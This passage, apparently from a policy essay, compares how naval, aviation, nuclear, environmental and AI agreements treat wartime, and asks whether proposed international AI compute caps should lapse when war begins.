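Other articles let parties depart from the limits without being at war. If a country outside the treaty built ships above the limits, Article 25 let a party exceed them too, but only as far as it thought its security required. The party first had to explain what it planned, consult the others and wait three months. In 1938 Japan was building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, but would not say whether it was building ships above the limits. The parties used Article 25 to raise the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

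Finke worries about a state outside an AI agreement that begins to catch up. Under a clause like Article 25, members would not have to choose between obeying the old limit and leaving the treaty, because they could raise the limit together and keep the other terms. But the method relied on slow construction. Three months was a short time compared with the length of a battleship project, and even then the new limit was well below what Japan was building.

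### What happened in September 1939

Britain suspended the 1936 treaty on 3 September 1939, the day it went to war (U.S. State Department, 1939). France's notice followed on 10 September, according to the American ambassador (Bullitt, 1939, *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*). On 21 September the US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, listed Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India as having suspended all their obligations (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Bullitt)*).

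Hull asked the French and Italian governments what they intended to do, since Article 24 required the remaining parties to consult, and told them in the same message that the United States meant to suspend. It did so on 2 October, and Hull (1939), in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, cited the suspensions by other parties as the reason. The United States was neutral and stayed out of the war for another two years.

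The war in Europe had thus released the world's largest navies from their limits in less than a month, and the consultation was a formality. Britain had also notified the Soviet Union and Poland, with which it had separate naval agreements. *Treaties Denounced* (1939), a brief report in New Zealand's Gisborne Herald, described Britain as denouncing its naval treaties, although Britain had written only of suspension in its note to the United States.

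The freedom mattered to the Americans, who would otherwise have broken the 1936 treaty in two ways. It limited an aircraft carrier to 23,000 tons, but the *Essex* class, which did much of the fighting in the Pacific, displaced about 27,000. The treaty also forbade parties to hand warships to a foreign navy, but in September 1940 the United States traded Britain fifty old destroyers for bases.

No party ever resumed its obligations. Article 24 required the parties to fix a date for resuming them after the war, but under Article 27 the treaty expired on 31 December 1942, while the war was still going on. The *Essex* entered service the same day. The suspension clause of the Washington treaty seems never to have been used, because Japan's notice in 1934 ended that treaty for all parties two years later. Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on the naval treaties, dates the end of naval limitation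 to 1936, three years before the war.

Drafters who copy such a clause would therefore be unwise to count on the treaty coming back into force when peace returns. They could at least keep its term from running out during a war, which could happen to the five-year agreement Finke proposes.

### Aviation and radio

The Chicago Convention of 1944 governs international civil aviation, including the right to fly over other countries and the licensing of pilots. It applies only to civil aircraft, so air forces are outside it in peace as well as war. Under Article 89, the convention does not affect the "freedom of action" of states affected by war, whether they are fighting or neutral. A state that declares a national emergency and notifies the convention's council has the same freedom.

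Unlike the naval clauses, Article 89 does not require a state at war to give notice or consult, and it lists no duties that continue during war. Its effects have been milder than its wording suggests, because a government at war has little to gain from abandoning the common technical standards. If its aircraft and pilots ignored them, other countries would not let its airlines land.

A 1972 World Court ruling also narrowed this freedom. India had closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft in 1971, after hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore. Pakistan complained to the convention's council, and India replied that the convention was no longer in operation between the two countries, which had fought a war in 1965. The court ruled that the council could hear the case, because a state cannot escape a treaty's procedure for settling disputes merely by claiming that the treaty has lapsed.

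The other development followed the shooting down of a Korean airliner by a Soviet fighter in 1983. The parties then added Article 3 *bis*, under which states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In May 2025 the council found that Russia had broken its duties under air law in the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over the battlefield in eastern Ukraine in 2014. Russia rejects the finding. Article 3 *bis* preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, so it is weaker than an absolute clause. Still, it shows that parties can strengthen one duty in an otherwise permissive treaty after a disaster.

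The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union similarly leaves states "their entire freedom" over military radio installations. Those installations must still, so far as possible, follow the rules on helping people in distress and avoiding harmful interference.

### Nuclear energy

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has no war clause. Under Article I, states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them, or control over them, to anyone, and under Article II the other parties promise not to receive them. These promises were awkward for NATO because the United States kept nuclear bombs in allied countries, and in a war allied pilots would have dropped some of them.

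In 1967, American officials gave their allies written answers about the draft Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the administration sent the answers to the Senate the following year. The officials said that stationing American nuclear bombs in Europe was lawful because it transferred neither the weapons nor control of them "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", at which point the treaty "would no longer be controlling". Soviet negotiators saw the answers and did not publicly object.

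Critics reply that a few governments cannot add an exception for war to a treaty that nearly every state has joined, and that most of those states never agreed to the exception. They point to the 1985 review conference, whose final declaration referred to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons "under any circumstances". The dispute has never reached a court. Whether or not the American reading is legally sound, it would end the ban on transfers when a transfer would be most dangerous.

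The same could happen under the AI drafts, which also do not address war. A powerful member could privately tell its allies that a compute cap lapses when war begins, and plan accordingly, while other members believed the cap would still apply.

Nuclear safeguards, the inspections that keep civilian material out of weapons, allow a different sort of exception. The treaty bans nuclear weapons but allows some military uses of nuclear energy, such as submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's model inspection agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military use. The state must tell the agency, promise not to use the material in weapons, and report its total quantity and composition. The state and the agency agree on how long the arrangement will last, but the agency neither approves the military activity nor receives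 classified information about it. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

No state has yet used paragraph 14. Canada considered doing so for a submarine fleet that it cancelled in 1989, and Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have discussed arrangements with the agency. The exemption applies in both peace and war, and it removes the inspectors but keeps the ban on weapons. Some analysts fear that a state could use this gap in inspections to hide a weapons programme, since naval fuel can be highly enriched. The lighter checks that MIRI's draft allows at military data centres raise a similar fear, which is greater because chips can switch quickly from running models to training them.

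### Laws on AI itself

Existing law on AI goes further and leaves defence out. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature. Its Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence". It also lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, provided these respect international law.

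The European Union's AI Act, also of 2024, does not cover systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War* (Torregrosa Basco, 2026), written for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, reports that some member states objected during the final negotiations. They feared that the proposed text would make European companies less competitive, and the final version met their objections. The legal justification for the exclusion is that national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

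The Act applies when a police force adopts a system built for the army, but exempts an army's use of a civilian system, with or without changes. Torregrosa Basco concludes that warfare, one of the most harmful uses of AI, is almost unregulated in Europe. She thinks a full law on military AI would probably require changes to the EU's founding treaties, though the Union could already regulate research and sales and attach conditions to its defence funding.

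Both exemptions apply in peacetime as well as in war, and both reflect limits on the organisations that wrote the rules, so they tell us little about war itself. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, for example, already excluded national defence from its work. A compute cap with a similar exemption would hardly be a cap, because a defence ministry could train a model of any size while companies obeyed the limit. The drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Miotti avoid this problem because their limits bind governments as well as companies.

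### Duties of "total restraint"

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the World Court declined to read environmental treaties as duties of "total restraint" in war. It also discussed rules that states had written for war, including one in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids methods of warfare that may cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The court called the protocol's environmental provisions "powerful constraints" on the states that had accepted them.

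The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 is the better comparison with AI, because it governs a technology. American aircraft had seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to wash out enemy supply routes. The convention forbids hostile use of techniques that alter the weather or other natural processes, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Farmers may still seed clouds over their crops, and the convention has no time limit and no exit clause. It shows that a lasting ban can apply to a useful technology in wartime. However, it bans only one hostile use of the technology, which armies had found disappointing.

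The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on armed conflict and treaties have an annex listing the types of treaty whose subject suggests that they continue, at least in part, during war. The list includes treaties on the environment, human rights, international rivers and the settlement of disputes, but not treaties on arms limitation or the regulation of technology. A compute cap without a war clause would therefore start with no presumption that it continued during war, unless judges accepted it as a treaty that protects the environment or human life.

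### Unsuitable, or only unpopular?

| Agreement | What happens in war | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | A party may suspend after notice, and others may follow | The bans on refitting condemned ships and on using ships built for others |
| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | They apply | Everything |
| London naval treaty, 1936 | A party may suspend any or all duties | Duties to notify and consult |
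| Chicago Convention, 1944 | States keep their freedom of action | Nothing named in Article 89 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No provision; the United States considers that it ceases to control | Disputed |
| Environmental Modification Convention, 1977 | It applies | Everything |
| EU and Council of Europe rules on AI, 2024 | Defence is outside them, in peace as in war | Rules for civilian uses |

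This record supports a reasonable case against absolute language for AI. Negotiators who limited quantities of arms let states drop the limits in war, and they were probably right about what states would accept. If the American navy had kept to the 1936 limits, it would have fought Japan, which had no limits, with smaller carriers. Negotiators did insist on absolute rules for submarines, which navies badly wanted to use, and both sides broke them.

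But the battleship treaties were meant to save money, and governments do not try to economise on their navies during a war. Salmond's argument for suspending the limits in war depended on that purpose. MIRI's draft is meant to keep anyone from building an uncontrollable AI, and that purpose would remain in wartime. Article XXII would suit only a government that regarded the cap mainly as a way to avoid an expensive race.

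Suspending limits would also have a much faster effect on AI than it did on ships. Britain's limits ended on the first day of the war, but no battleship it began after that day was finished before the war ended, so the peacetime limits continued to shape its fleet for years. If a compute cap lapsed on the day of an invasion, the largest data centres could exceed it within hours. A limit on the number of chips a country owns would have a more lasting effect, as the naval limits did, because factories need time to make more.

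The choice of precedents is also biased. Matthew Costlow of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, argues that arms control usually endorses decisions governments have already made at home. He says the Washington limits matched what American, British and Japanese leaders wanted anyway. Since 1919, for instance, Britain had told its armed forces to plan their budgets on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years. On this view, a permissive war clause is evidence of what the signatories wanted, but weak evidence of whether a stricter one would have worked. The same reasoning applies to the weather convention, whose parties gave up something they did not much want.

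None of the governments in these negotiations believed that the technology might kill everyone if one state kept developing it during a war, so the record does not prove that absolute language is unsuitable for AI. It is strong evidence that such language would be unpopular, which is nearly as serious a problem for a compute cap. The United States and Britain could join the Washington treaty knowing that they could drop its limits if they had to fight. A cap that needs both the United States and China would require them to sign without that option, and Costlow's argument implies that no wording will persuade them to do so unless their leaders already fear what they are building.
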